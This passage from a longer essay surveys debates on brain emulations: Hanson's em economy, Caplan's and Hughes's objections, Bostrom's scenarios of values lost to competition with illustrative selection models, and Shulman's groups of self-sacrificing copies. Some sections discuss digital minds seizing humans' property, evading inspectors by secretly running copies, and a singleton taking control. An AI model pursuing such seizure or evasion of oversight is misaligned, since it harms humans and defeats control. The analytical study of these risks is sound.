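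Age would also affect temperament. Hanson expects most ems to be at least fifty in subjective years, because he thinks that is when productivity peaks in many jobs. He expects older ems to lie less, commit less crime, be more agreeable and prefer peace to excitement. Humans ordinarily mature this way, and experience would produce the same change in ems even without competition.

### Minds too complicated to redesign

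Hanson thinks the makers of ems could not produce workers much less human than a hard-working believer with a spouse, even if such strong selection led employers to want them. The makers would have copied brains without understanding how they work. They could make useful small adjustments, enlarge or shrink some brain regions, and weaken an inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but they would be unlikely to remove a major human capacity. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that brain software is far more tightly integrated than the software people write, which relies on separate modules. Removing one part of an integrated system is likely to damage others.

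He also predicts that the longest-lasting features would be those that support social interaction, those that serve as shared standards, and those that humans have in common with most other mammals. A clan that lost its capacity for friendship might no longer be able to work with other clans, much as a company that invented its own alphabet would struggle to find customers.

A reader who commented on Caplan's review couldn't imagine engineers learning to emulate a brain without also learning how its components work, especially with an endless supply of emulated brains to experiment on. Speedup strengthens this objection, because an em era of two calendar years would give neuroscientists running at k = 1,000 two thousand subjective years to study minds like their own, with saved states for repeating any experiment. Hanson accepts that they would eventually learn enough to make larger changes,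 and in 1994 he wrote that the upload era would then be over. Ignorance would therefore keep ems recognisably human only for a limited time, which might seem very short to people living at ordinary speed.

### Value change as the normal case

Hanson thinks that even large changes in values would not show that something had gone wrong with emulation. He begins *The Age of Em* by telling readers that their ancestors behaved very differently, and that readers probably attribute the difference to moral progress. He thinks it owes more to people adapting to new situations. Our descendants will face new situations too, and their values will change whether or not they have biological brains. Human culture can already support a very wide range of values, and ems would inherit that flexibility. Hanson doesn't see how replacing human workers with machines would make value drift much worse.

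Caplan doubts that people have changed so much, because he finds Shakespeare's characters and the historians of ancient Rome as easy to believe as modern ones. Hanson calls this a minor point in his introduction and says that few people have read as much history as Caplan. Neither view makes emulation look especially dangerous. If human nature has barely changed in two thousand years, it might survive another thousand on a computer, and if it has changed a great deal, the change to em values would be of a familiar kind. But no society in human history has descended from a thousand selected people and their copies.

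Speed also weakens the comparison with ordinary generations. A grandmother who dislikes her grandchildren's values usually has decades to argue with them, and she dies before their own grandchildren take over. A human living beside ems running at k = 1,000 would have about nine days to argue with each new generation.

Much of the change may not be very deep. In the abstract of a talk listed under Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Hanson points out that decision theory treats a person's values as fixed, while beliefs change with evidence. He suggests that when people talk about values, they often mean something more changeable, such as the symbols that hold a faction together. An em clan that took up hymns and deference to superiors might have changed its symbols more than its basic wants. Humans would still have to live with the results, because people fight over symbols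 too.

Hanson also weighs the interests of humans and ems differently from most people. When Caplan asked him to rate futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), he gave 2 to one in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out, according to Econlib (2016). He gave 5 to a future that reaches the em stage, and lowered that only to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. Caplan answered that human extinction would be the worst thing ever to happen and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson replied that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm if the whole future is worth a huge amount. He counts ems as descendants whose lives matter as much as anyone else's, so he can consider an em world a success even if it completely fails the compatibility standard.

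He has continued to defend this general position. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, September 2025) replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He summarises one of their main claims as the view that knowing how a mind was selected or trained tells you little about what it will want outside that setting. His title suggests that he thinks such reasoning proves too much. The claim would also apply to ems, because evolution shaped human brains for life in small groups of people who all thought at the same speed. Hanson presented the em scenario again in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

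In another post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats competition among artificial minds as a possible remedy for cultural drift. People resist letting capitalism control more of human life, but they might let it control the world of AIs or ems, where it could eliminate norms that work badly. He thinks this would fail if people loved these minds enough to protect them from the market, or feared them enough to force human culture on them. A commenter asked why humans would want the cultures of these minds to become better adapted, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

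### Caplan on obedience and fear

Caplan's most important objection concerns which people employers would copy. Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how humans usually behave, but he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have almost no private life and serve without complaint. If they did, he argues, most of the book's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

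Hanson replies that workers have changed a great deal in the past and remained recognisable. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week. Employees today accept far more open ranking and control than most foragers or farmers would have. He adds in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name any who are.

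Hanson also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan published the results in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It and lowered his estimate of Hanson's error rate from at least 90 per cent to 80 per cent. By Hanson's count, Caplan had disagreed with 63 per cent of the claims, and half of those disagreements came from seeing ems as robot-like. The exercise couldn't settle who was right, but it showed how many of the predictions depend on the workers' character.

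Caplan expects ems to be slaves because most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard them as human. Owners could then choose both the donor and the copy's living conditions. Hanson answers in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the donor's brain, so donors would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless somebody killed them against their will. That protects the first copies only as long as their owners keep their promises. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves who stole a single copy could enslave millions of duplicates.

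Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether fear would make ems productive. Hanson says that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that employers who need creativity and initiative use other methods. In his rejoinder, Caplan points out that Hanson's evidence comes mostly from workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. Caplan adds that slave owners punished inefficiently because they didn't know how much each slave could do, but the owner of a thousand identical copies would know almost exactly.

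Hanson's review of the historical research found that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, though Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that some statements in the review were wrong. Hanson also argues that an owner gains little by withholding wages that barely exceed the cost of hardware. But his estimate allows wages of up to four times that cost, which could leave an owner something to take. Caplan is right that we can learn little from studies of free employees about workers who can neither quit nor die without permission. His best example, however, is a few thousand scientists on one urgent project, which is weak evidence of how a whole economy would treat its most skilled workers.

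Docile ems would be poor company by human standards, but Caplan thinks they would pose no serious threat to mankind. That holds only if their owners are harmless too, because an obedient em is safe for its owner but could harm other people if the owner told it to.

### Growth and the risk to humans

Caplan calls the monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, shortages of natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replies that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that obstacles delayed those eras but didn't prevent them. Caplan answers that a monthly doubling would require society to overcome obstacles at an ever faster rate.

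The disagreement affects how quickly em values might change in calendar time. If the world economy grew at 6 per cent a year, about twice its recent rate, it would double roughly every twelve years. At k = 7, a career of 83 subjective years would fit into that period, so ems would no longer need to run a thousand times faster than humans to keep their training useful. Employers might still want faster workers to finish projects sooner. But if most ems ran at k = 7, a thousand subjective years of cultural change would take about 140 calendar years, giving humans much longer to respond.

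Hanson hopes that humans will live comfortably as the retirees of the em world, because they would own much of the property from which it grew. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would endanger the laws and financial systems everyone relies on. Humans without assets, charity or government support would probably starve, because hardly any could compete with ems for wages.

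Caplan answered by supposing that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property. Over n generations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^n. Caplan got about 40 per cent for a single calendar year, which requires roughly 100 generations. At k = 1,000 and 25 years to a generation, there would be only 40 generations, and the risk would be 18 per cent. That is still very high, although the 0.5 per cent figure is invented for illustration. The formula also treats each generation as an independent risk, which may be wrong if the same ems stay in charge for centuries. Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope" rather than a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the first year or two. Caplan complained that this left his argument unanswered.

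Hanson's 1994 essay has a better answer, which is that violence is less common between groups that live together. Short people could plausibly kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't, because they live among tall people and some of their best friends are tall. He therefore advised integrating ems as fully as possible and warned against treating them as property or banishing them to space or the seas. Yet in *The Age of Em* humans live far from the em cities and can talk to ems only at human speed. An em might complete its whole career during a human friend's month-long holiday. Running ems at the speed that suits the economy would therefore prevent most of the friendships on which Hanson's argument for peace depends.

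### Hughes and the choice to regulate

The bioethicist James Hughes objected that Hanson treats a political choice as if it were a law of nature. Hughes had called the upload scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, and he and Hanson argued about it online in 2006. Their exchange appeared as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hanson protested that he had been forecasting rather than recommending, and that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first and then ask how particular rules would change it.

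Hughes denied that selection for people willing to work for very little was inevitable, because a society that disliked this pressure could create different pressures. He proposed limiting everyone to 50 hours of work a week, banning drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and requiring uploads to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on unpaid pursuits of their own. He also favoured limits on copying, and argued that only existing people have rights, so nobody wrongs an upload by never creating it.

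Hanson answered that wages could stay far above the cost of hardware only if the authorities prevented the vast majority of possible uploads from existing. To stop selection as well, they would have to severely limit how many copies anyone made. He also thought it good to create someone whose life is worth living, so he saw preventing such lives as a drawback of these limits, though not necessarily a decisive one.

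They disagreed about redistribution for a similar reason. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor. Hanson asked which poor he meant, since a clan of a million badly paid copies could be poor when counted as individuals but very rich when counted as a clan. Hughes admitted this was a serious problem and suggested a legislature with two houses, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Counting each copy separately would also give ems a reason to make more copies to collect more votes or benefits.

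Enforcement would be difficult too. Hanson imagines an upload who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year per worker, and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost him $1 million a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. His copies are unlikely to report him, so inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than about ten times their unregulated level.

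Hughes replied that people also evade taxes and labour laws today, and that the remedy is better enforcement, which new technology could make cheaper. He and Hanson agreed that a minimum wage for uploads would require global governance, because otherwise employers would move to wherever the rule didn't apply. Speed would make enforcement harder. If human inspectors took a week to obtain a warrant, John Smith's copies at k = 1,000 would have 19 subjective years to move the business, so the inspectors would probably have to be ems too.

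## Bostrom's two scenarios of values lost to competition

Hanson expects ems to stay recognisably human at first because nobody will know how to take a mind apart. Nick Bostrom asks what competition would do once somebody knows how. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he starts from the copying and falling wages in Hanson's 1994 essay and describes two ways a rich and growing civilisation could lose everything that makes life worth living.

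Bostrom is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. This view holds that evolution will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has already led from simple replicators to conscious, reasoning creatures. Bostrom objects that past progress may have been luck. If life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, the observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of success. And even a reliable trend can end when conditions change.

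Bostrom recommends agnosticism about whether his two scenarios are the default course of events, because he sees no strong reason to think that they are or that they are not. He argues that if competition does lead this way, only certain remedies could stop it.

### Minds that hire out their functions

In the first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, later a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and manages her life better than she could.

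Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. What remains could be a network of modules trading with each other, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares such a network to a company or a state, which most people value only for what it does for the people in it. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he calls a world made up entirely of such networks "A Disneyland without children." He would object that nobody in this world could enjoy its wealth, not that machines had replaced biological humans.

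The scenario depends on modules being separable. Bostrom grants that a mathematics module might work only with a particular language module, and that both might need a particular executive module, in which case outsourcing would hardly work. Hanson's view that brain software is tightly integrated also suggests that modules would be hard to separate. But human-like minds may be the best design only for neurons, which can't be copied at will or send large amounts of data from one brain to another. Rented modules also needn't come from a brain, since a program written from scratch to do the same job would put the same pressure on uploads to stop doing it themselves.

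It is less clear when consciousness would disappear. People who use calculators are as conscious as people who do sums by hand, and an upload who outsourced her arithmetic would presumably be conscious too. If she gives up a millionth of her mental functions at a time, each step may leave her better off, and neither she nor anyone else may recognise which step she should refuse. There is no agreed test for consciousness that could be used to check her along the way.

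### Conscious minds that only work

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the minds stay conscious but lose everything people do for its own sake, such as joking, dancing, making friends, bringing up children and playing sport. The fittest way of life might be ceaseless, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

Hanson's ems work long hours too, but they keep some leisure, friendship and romance. Bostrom asks why anyone should be confident that such pursuits will remain useful. He fears that other minds will outcompete "eudaemonic agents", his term for minds that remain conscious and keep some pursuits worth having for their own sake.

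His scenarios therefore mainly concern the human-range standard rather than compatibility, since a world of joyless drudges might still pay living humans generous pensions.

### Why human pleasures might not last

People now enjoy leisure and high incomes partly because their inherited desires don't match modern circumstances, a mismatch Hanson also described. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Before contraception, a desire for sex and a fondness for children were enough to produce large families. Bostrom cites a twin study in which women with a university education had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. He concludes that human nature is in "evolutionary disequilibrium". If technology and society stopped changing, selection would in time favour people who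 directly wanted many children, or who hated birth control. A culture that taught those attitudes could spread even sooner.

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never escape poverty for good because, as Bostrom (2009) summarises him, better conditions would let more of their children survive until food ran short again. The last two centuries seem to refute him. Bostrom attributes this to most people not wanting as many children as they could have, and to children taking about fifteen years to grow up. Copying would remove the delay, and selection would then weaken the reluctance to have more offspring, as in Hanson's economy.

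Expansion into space could not keep incomes high for long either. Bostrom notes that even if colonists spread out at the speed of light, resources would grow only roughly with the square of time, while a freely copying population grows exponentially and might double within days.

Disequilibrium doesn't explain why people dance and tell jokes, since people in the Stone Age did so too. These activities may be signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so the tail is evidence of health, and a witty or musical person may be showing off a good brain in the same way. Perhaps uploads would keep music and humour to impress each other. Bostrom doubts this for three reasons. First, much display in nature is about attracting mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Second, uploads may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank already judges a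 customer's wealth by his statements rather than his Rolex, and an employer could test an upload in a simulation or have an auditor inspect it. Third, display can be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America competed by destroying their own wealth.

Play is similarly vulnerable. *Multipolar Scenarios* points out that young animals play mainly to learn skills, which a mind copied from a trained adult already has. But a pleasure can serve several purposes. Conversation may impress people, but it also helps them plan, make up after a quarrel and find out what has gone wrong at work. Conversation might therefore survive the loss of one of these purposes.

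### Extinction and a shrinking share

Minds that keep their leisure could lose out in two ways. They could lose their resources to more efficient competitors and die out, or they could survive indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth fell towards zero.

Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99 per cent of all wealth and their wealth grows by 1 per cent a round, while their competitors' wealth grows by about 3 per cent. After 464 rounds, the eudaemonic agents are a hundred times richer than at the start but own only 1 per cent of the total. Bostrom still calls such an outcome a disaster, because the competitors have used up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who only wanted a secure home for existing people might be fairly content with it.

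They would be content only if their property was safe. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Bostrom imagines clans with different habits. Some spend what they own and end up poor. Some invest but copy themselves until their members can barely survive. Others let their numbers grow more slowly than their capital and become richer per head. If a government took from this last group to support everyone else's copies, all the clans would move towards subsistence. If it didn't, the thriftiest clans would come to own most of the economy, as "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge". This competition selects for unwillingness to spend as well as for hard work.

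Biological humans could become richer in such an economy even as their share of its wealth shrank. But someone with both money and skill can often earn a better return than someone with money alone, and humans competing with fast digital minds would have only money.

### How quickly selection could work

Bostrom gives no figure for how fast the less playful minds would take over, beyond saying that with uploads the "long run" may be quite short. A simple model shows what the speed depends on. Let p(n) be the share of the population with no interest in leisure after n rounds of copying, and let g be the factor by which the odds of belonging to this type grow in each round. Then

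p(n)/(1 − p(n)) = gⁿ × p(0)/(1 − p(0)).

If the leisure-free type begins at 1 per cent, its odds are 1 to 99, and they must grow 9,801-fold for it to reach 99 per cent. With g = 1.02, that takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.02), or about 464 rounds. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows whether giving up leisure would be an advantage.

How long 464 rounds take depends on what causes a round.

| Cause of a round | Time to reach 99% at k = 1 | Time to reach 99% at k = 1,000 |
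|---|---|---|
| Hardware doubles every calendar month | 39 years | 39 years |
| Employers replace workers every subjective year | 464 years | 5.6 months |
| Employers replace workers every subjective day | 464 days | 11 hours |

In the first row, copies fill the new hardware each month, and the leisure-free type gets slightly more than its share of the places. Thinking faster doesn't bring the next batch of hardware sooner, so ems at k = 1,000 live through 39,000 subjective years while the change happens. In the last row, the amount of hardware is fixed. Employers delete each worker at the end of a subjective day and start another, slightly favouring the type that did better. At k = 1,000 a subjective day lasts 86 seconds, so the whole change could happen in a single night. The pace of selection depends on how often copies are replaced, and thinking speed matters only if it makes replacement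 more frequent.

Replacing emulations changes the population's values only if the employer also chooses between different minds. Restarting one woman from the same saved state a million times would leave those values unchanged.

The change would look harmless for a long time, since the leisure-free type would still be under 7 per cent of the population after 100 rounds and wouldn't reach half until round 232. Starting out very rare would protect the others less than one might expect. If only one mind in a million started with no interest in leisure, the type would reach 99 per cent in about 930 rounds, roughly twice as many as if it had started at 1 per cent.

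Real employers might act much faster than the model implies. Once they knew that one saved state did 2 per cent more work than another, they could copy every new worker from the better one the next morning. A commenter on Hanson's blog made a similar point about engineering, saying that an em that did the same job with 10 per cent less processing power could take over a whole industry.

### Choosing and editing the workers

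*Multipolar Scenarios* describes how employers might do this. A customer service agent may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, so they could erase him every evening, like one of Hanson's spurs. A few trainees would run continuously for years, with coaches and assessors, and the best would become templates for millions of copies a day. Every copy would benefit from even a tiny improvement to its template, so employers would search hard for improvements.

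A typical copy would wake up remembering that he had graduated top of his class, taken a holiday, slept well and heard a rousing speech. He would be eager to start and, like Hanson's ems, not much troubled that he would end that evening. Frequent resets would also prevent workers from plotting against their owners.

Bostrom argues that it would hardly matter whether such a worker was legally a slave, because a slave and a free worker on a subsistence wage both get the bare necessities. If the law made employers pay more, investors could pick workers who would willingly hand the surplus back. Hanson calls this idea fanciful in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter. He says, as in his argument with Caplan, that such low wages leave almost nothing to take, and that most poor people in history lived quite differently from slaves. Another participant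 thought workers willing to return the surplus would be easy to find, since some people already don't identify with a future copy and might agree to almost anything happening to it.

It is also uncertain whether the workers would enjoy their lives. In worldwide surveys that Bostrom cites, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. That average is weak evidence about ems whose owners can adjust their mood, because the owners would choose whatever mood produced the most work. That mood might be joyful eagerness, in which case the em economy could be close to paradise, or it might equally be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Human cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that one was doing well, and a worker with nobody to impress might not need it. Bostrom would want somebody to be able to step in if things went badly, and the minds to have some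 way to end their own existence if life became permanently worse than death.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a blog, thinks editing would go much further than Hanson allows. In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, he points out that drugs can already suppress sexual desire and improve concentration. Engineers could produce the same effects in one small part of an em's brain, without the side effects. They could test each change on thousands of copies and reload any that went wrong. Stimulants might leave workers unable to let their minds wander. If employers also controlled the parts of the brain that produce reward, a worker might never think, or want to think, about anything except the task.

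Alexander sees these edited ems as a step towards an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, though he is not sure he interprets Land correctly. He imagines a company that makes car batteries. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search program and its chief executive with an algorithm. Its shareholders are now banks run by other algorithms, and its customers are companies that ship raw materials to other companies. Each replacement saves money, and the economy ends up huge, efficient and pointless. This is close to Bostrom's first scenario, except that whole people are replaced instead of parts of their minds.

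In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, apparently not mainly because breaks motivate them. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build good relationships, which love and sex can help to form. Because these habits evolved to help people compete, Hanson expects employers to adapt them for new purposes before considering discarding them. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes many long essays, is the kind of person employers would copy largely unchanged.

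The reply is strong on mind-wandering, because an idea has to occur to the person doing the work. It is weaker on rest, because each of Hanson's spurs starts from a rested mind and ends before it needs to sleep. Production would depend on rest, but almost no individual worker would get any. A happy marriage could play the same role, as a memory that makes the copies cheerful. Hanson limits his answer to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances.

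Hanson and Alexander also disagree about values. Hanson compares people who reject an em future to parents who disown a child, and in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18* he urges them to study em lives closely before they decide. He points out that foragers despised farmers and farmers despised city people. Alexander accepts that his own society would have horrified his ancestors, but he doesn't think this obliges him to approve of whatever comes next. He says his values may be an accident of time and place, but "they're my provincial arbitrary values", and he is willing to defend them.

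### Prevention, taxes and a single world power

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic minds if competition does work against them. The first is to prevent other kinds of mind from arising. Software can prevent copying errors by checking that a copy is identical to the original before running it. But new kinds of mind could also arise as uploads combine modules, enhance themselves, pick up new ideas or grow older. Preventing this would require a society that allowed no experimentation or change, which he finds undesirable in itself. It would also be too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to do so, and he sees no practical and ethical way to exclude them.

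The second approach is to change which minds succeed. A government could ban outsourcing, but it would be more efficient to tax it and subsidise minds that keep their human-like architecture, because people would then outsource only where it brought the greatest benefit. Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate every other kind of mind. Unconscious robots could be very useful to eudaemonic agents, as other species are to humans now, as long as they didn't take over the resources those agents live on.

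The selection model suggests that such a tax might have to be set precisely. If each type makes copies in proportion to its after-tax income, a tax of just under 2 per cent on the leisure-free type would cancel its advantage. A tax of 1 per cent would only lengthen the takeover from 464 rounds to about 940. Even the right tax fails if minds change their own values. If one eudaemonic mind in a thousand lost its interest in leisure each round, and none ever regained it, half would have lost it after about 690 rounds, even without competition.

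Bostrom gives three reasons why private spending by people who value art and friendship may not be enough to preserve them without government help. More productive minds may steal from these people or bend the law in their own favour. Eudaemonic minds may change, or have descendants who want something else; he suggests in a footnote that an upload could appoint a trusted copy to undo changes the upload wouldn't have approved of. And millions of people might want the distant future to contain happy minds, but each might spend her money on something else because she knows her own contribution would make almost no difference.

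A single country couldn't solve the problem either. If it taxed outsourcing and its neighbour didn't, the neighbour would grow faster, and selection would begin again between countries. Foreseeing this, the first country might abandon its policy before it had lost any ground. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a very powerful machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. Because it would have no rivals, it could survive without being maximally productive.

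A singleton might also form after a war. Bostrom doubts that it would be a simple contest between the two kinds of mind. Coalitions would bargain for support, and some eudaemonic minds might join the winning side in return for permanent protection. He regards war as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach an outcome that people could agree on in advance. In *Multipolar Scenarios* he adds that a technological breakthrough could also produce a singleton. If emulated researchers made one within days or hours, a small lead could become decisive. Shulman's groups of self-sacrificing copies would be another route.

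A singleton could itself be oppressive, and then the oppression would be global and permanent. Uploads don't age, so nobody could count on outliving a dictator. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and says that even if a singleton is the only remedy, whether anyone should work towards one now is a separate question. There is no evidence that the two scenarios are the default, so a permanent world government would be a very drastic precaution against them.

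One participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed a milder arrangement in which the law would treat all copies of a person as one unit, with a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed share of income. A person who made a million copies would then have to support them out of her own share. Others replied that somebody would have to stop the more efficient units from robbing the less efficient ones, and that a power able to do this everywhere would already be a singleton. Most minds would still be poor, because most of them would belong to the units that had chosen to make the most copies.

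Partial enforcement might be enough, as it is with crime, which most governments keep tolerable without eliminating. Governments could ignore minds that had dropped some valued trait until those minds made up, say, 2 per cent of the population, and only then act. In the model, the leisure-free type takes about 197 rounds to grow from 2 per cent to half. With monthly hardware doublings, governments would have sixteen years to respond. With daily replacement at k = 1,000, they would have less than five hours, too little time for a human parliament to act. Governments would also need to be able to tell which minds had lost the trait. Hours worked would be easy to count, but counting conscious minds might be impossible.

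### Competing now and enjoying it later

Both scenarios assume that minds which value leisure spend time on it while their rivals work. Those minds could instead work as hard as their rivals and enjoy themselves once the competition was over.

Two civilisations might race to colonise an empty universe, one wanting only to spread and the other wanting eventually to fill the galaxies with happy people. The second can send out the same self-copying probes with one extra instruction about what to do at the end. It might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and slow the probe by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind its rival. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end before so small a gap could matter.

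The selection model gives a similar result. If caring about happiness puts a mind at a disadvantage of one part in a billion per round instead of 2 per cent, the indifferent type takes about nine billion rounds to go from 1 to 99 per cent. Even with a round every subjective day at k = 1,000, that is about 25,000 calendar years. A small disadvantage can still add up over enough rounds, but there would be plenty of time to agree on a remedy.

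This kind of patience better suits values about the distant future, such as wanting there to be happy people in a million years. It doesn't help someone who wants to play the cello with her friends on Thursday, or a worker who lives for only a day and so can't enjoy anything later. Bostrom's list of threatened pleasures consists mostly of things people want for themselves and fairly soon. Competition might therefore leave someone's plans for the distant future intact while eliminating the life she would have liked to lead in the meantime.

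Waiting also works only if the mind that stops competing still wants what it wanted at the start. After several thousand subjective years of nothing but work, an upload might no longer care about the cello. She could save a copy of herself before the race and promise to restart it afterwards, but the version that had done all that work would decide whether to keep the promise.

An upload who designs improved successors and insists that each one share her values has to check every improvement for unwanted effects. A rival who is glad to see any descendant flourish can skip the checks and upgrade sooner. Competition could therefore also favour minds that care less about preserving their values, whatever those values are. Exact copies would need almost no checking, so the careful upload's disadvantage would be greatest where minds were changing fastest.

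Some people expect this pressure to end. One power might win outright and keep its goals forever, or all the competitors might learn to build successors that share their values perfectly. Competition would then still shape what minds did, but not what they ultimately wanted. Human history offers some evidence against the second possibility, since the societies that policed beliefs most strictly have not generally become the most powerful. But humans can't read each other's minds or store copies of themselves, and a society that could do both might preserve its values much more easily.

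Continued competition would not necessarily push every mind towards the same joyless optimum either. Minds have to adapt mostly to other minds, and more than one arrangement can be stable. If nearly all employers, customers and colleagues expect a sense of humour, a worker without one may do badly even if he works much longer hours. Living things have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years and still carry traits from very distant ancestors. The values of the first few thousand uploads could persist similarly, because later minds would have to get along in a society those uploads had built.

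## Shulman's groups of self-sacrificing copies

Carl Shulman describes keeping values fixed more directly, by stopping each copy before it has time to change and starting again from the same saved state. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, he uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that such groups would outperform emulations who care mainly about their own survival, and that their success could be very dangerous or very useful. He thought emulations would probably not arrive before other kinds of advanced AI, so his argument is about what would follow if they did.

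### Why groups that accept deletion get more done

People work much better at some times than at others, and they do no work while asleep. An operator who regularly saves an emulation's state can pick a save from when the emulation was working best. When a short task comes up, the operator starts a copy from that save, deletes the copy when the task is done, and runs a fresh copy on the same computer. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

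For example, an emulation who runs continuously might work ten hours in each subjective day at 60 per cent of her best pace, which is equivalent to six hours at her best. In the same running time, a series of fresh copies on the same computer would do 24 hours' work at that best pace, or four times as much. With hour-long tasks at k = 1,000, each copy would last 3.6 seconds, and the computer would run 24,000 of them in a calendar day. For longer jobs, one copy could learn the background material first, and the operator could then save her again and start the remaining tasks from the new saved state.

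Hanson's spurs save money in a similar way, but Shulman expects larger gains from training. A superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, start the next round from the best performers and delete the rest. It could also alter the brain model to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. Most alterations would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make her more productive. If each round took a subjective month and raised output by 1 per cent, a hundred rounds at k = 1,000 would take three days and make the workers 2.7 times as productive, though the easiest gains might run out well before the hundredth round.

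Copies who cared about their own survival would object to these experiments, since nearly all of them would end in the copy's deletion. Rivals could adopt any improvement that worked on every brain, but some improvements would depend on the peculiarities of one person's brain and so would give an advantage only to that person's copies.

### Who would agree to deletion

Shulman says that it doesn't matter why members accept deletion, and that some people today already have suitable beliefs. One such belief is about personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental connections. In his best-known example, a teletransporter destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or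 leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that he dies.

Shulman acknowledges that the survey doesn't quite cover the attitude a superorganism needs its members to have. The traveller has a successor who remembers stepping into the machine. A copy deleted after an afternoon's work has only siblings from the same saved state, who don't remember her afternoon. She would have to regard deletion as no worse than forgetting the afternoon, as some of Hanson's ems do.

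Other people might think that deletion is death but accept it for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. Someone who judges actions only by their results might accept replacement by a copy who would do more good.

Even a person who cares only about her own future has a reason to help create a superorganism. Before being copied, she cares equally about both people she will become, but afterwards each copy may care only about itself. If one copy could give the other ten more years by giving up an hour, the original would want it to do so, but the copy might refuse. Shulman concludes that the original would want to use the same experimental training on her copies, so that they care about each other as much as she cares about both of them.

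Identical minds don't automatically share aims. Ten copies of a selfish man may fight over one computer, because each wants himself to survive. The group needs members who put its interests above their own lives, though they can disagree about many other things. In his review on Econlib, Caplan expected employers to copy selfless workers. Such workers would meet only part of this requirement, because a worker who serves any employer without complaint would also serve a thief who had stolen her saved state.

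### How rivalry would spread superorganisms

Once copying has driven wages down to the cost of hardware, a lineage that does slightly more work can pay slightly more for computers, and its rivals can no longer afford the hardware they run on. Shulman thinks superorganisms could make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

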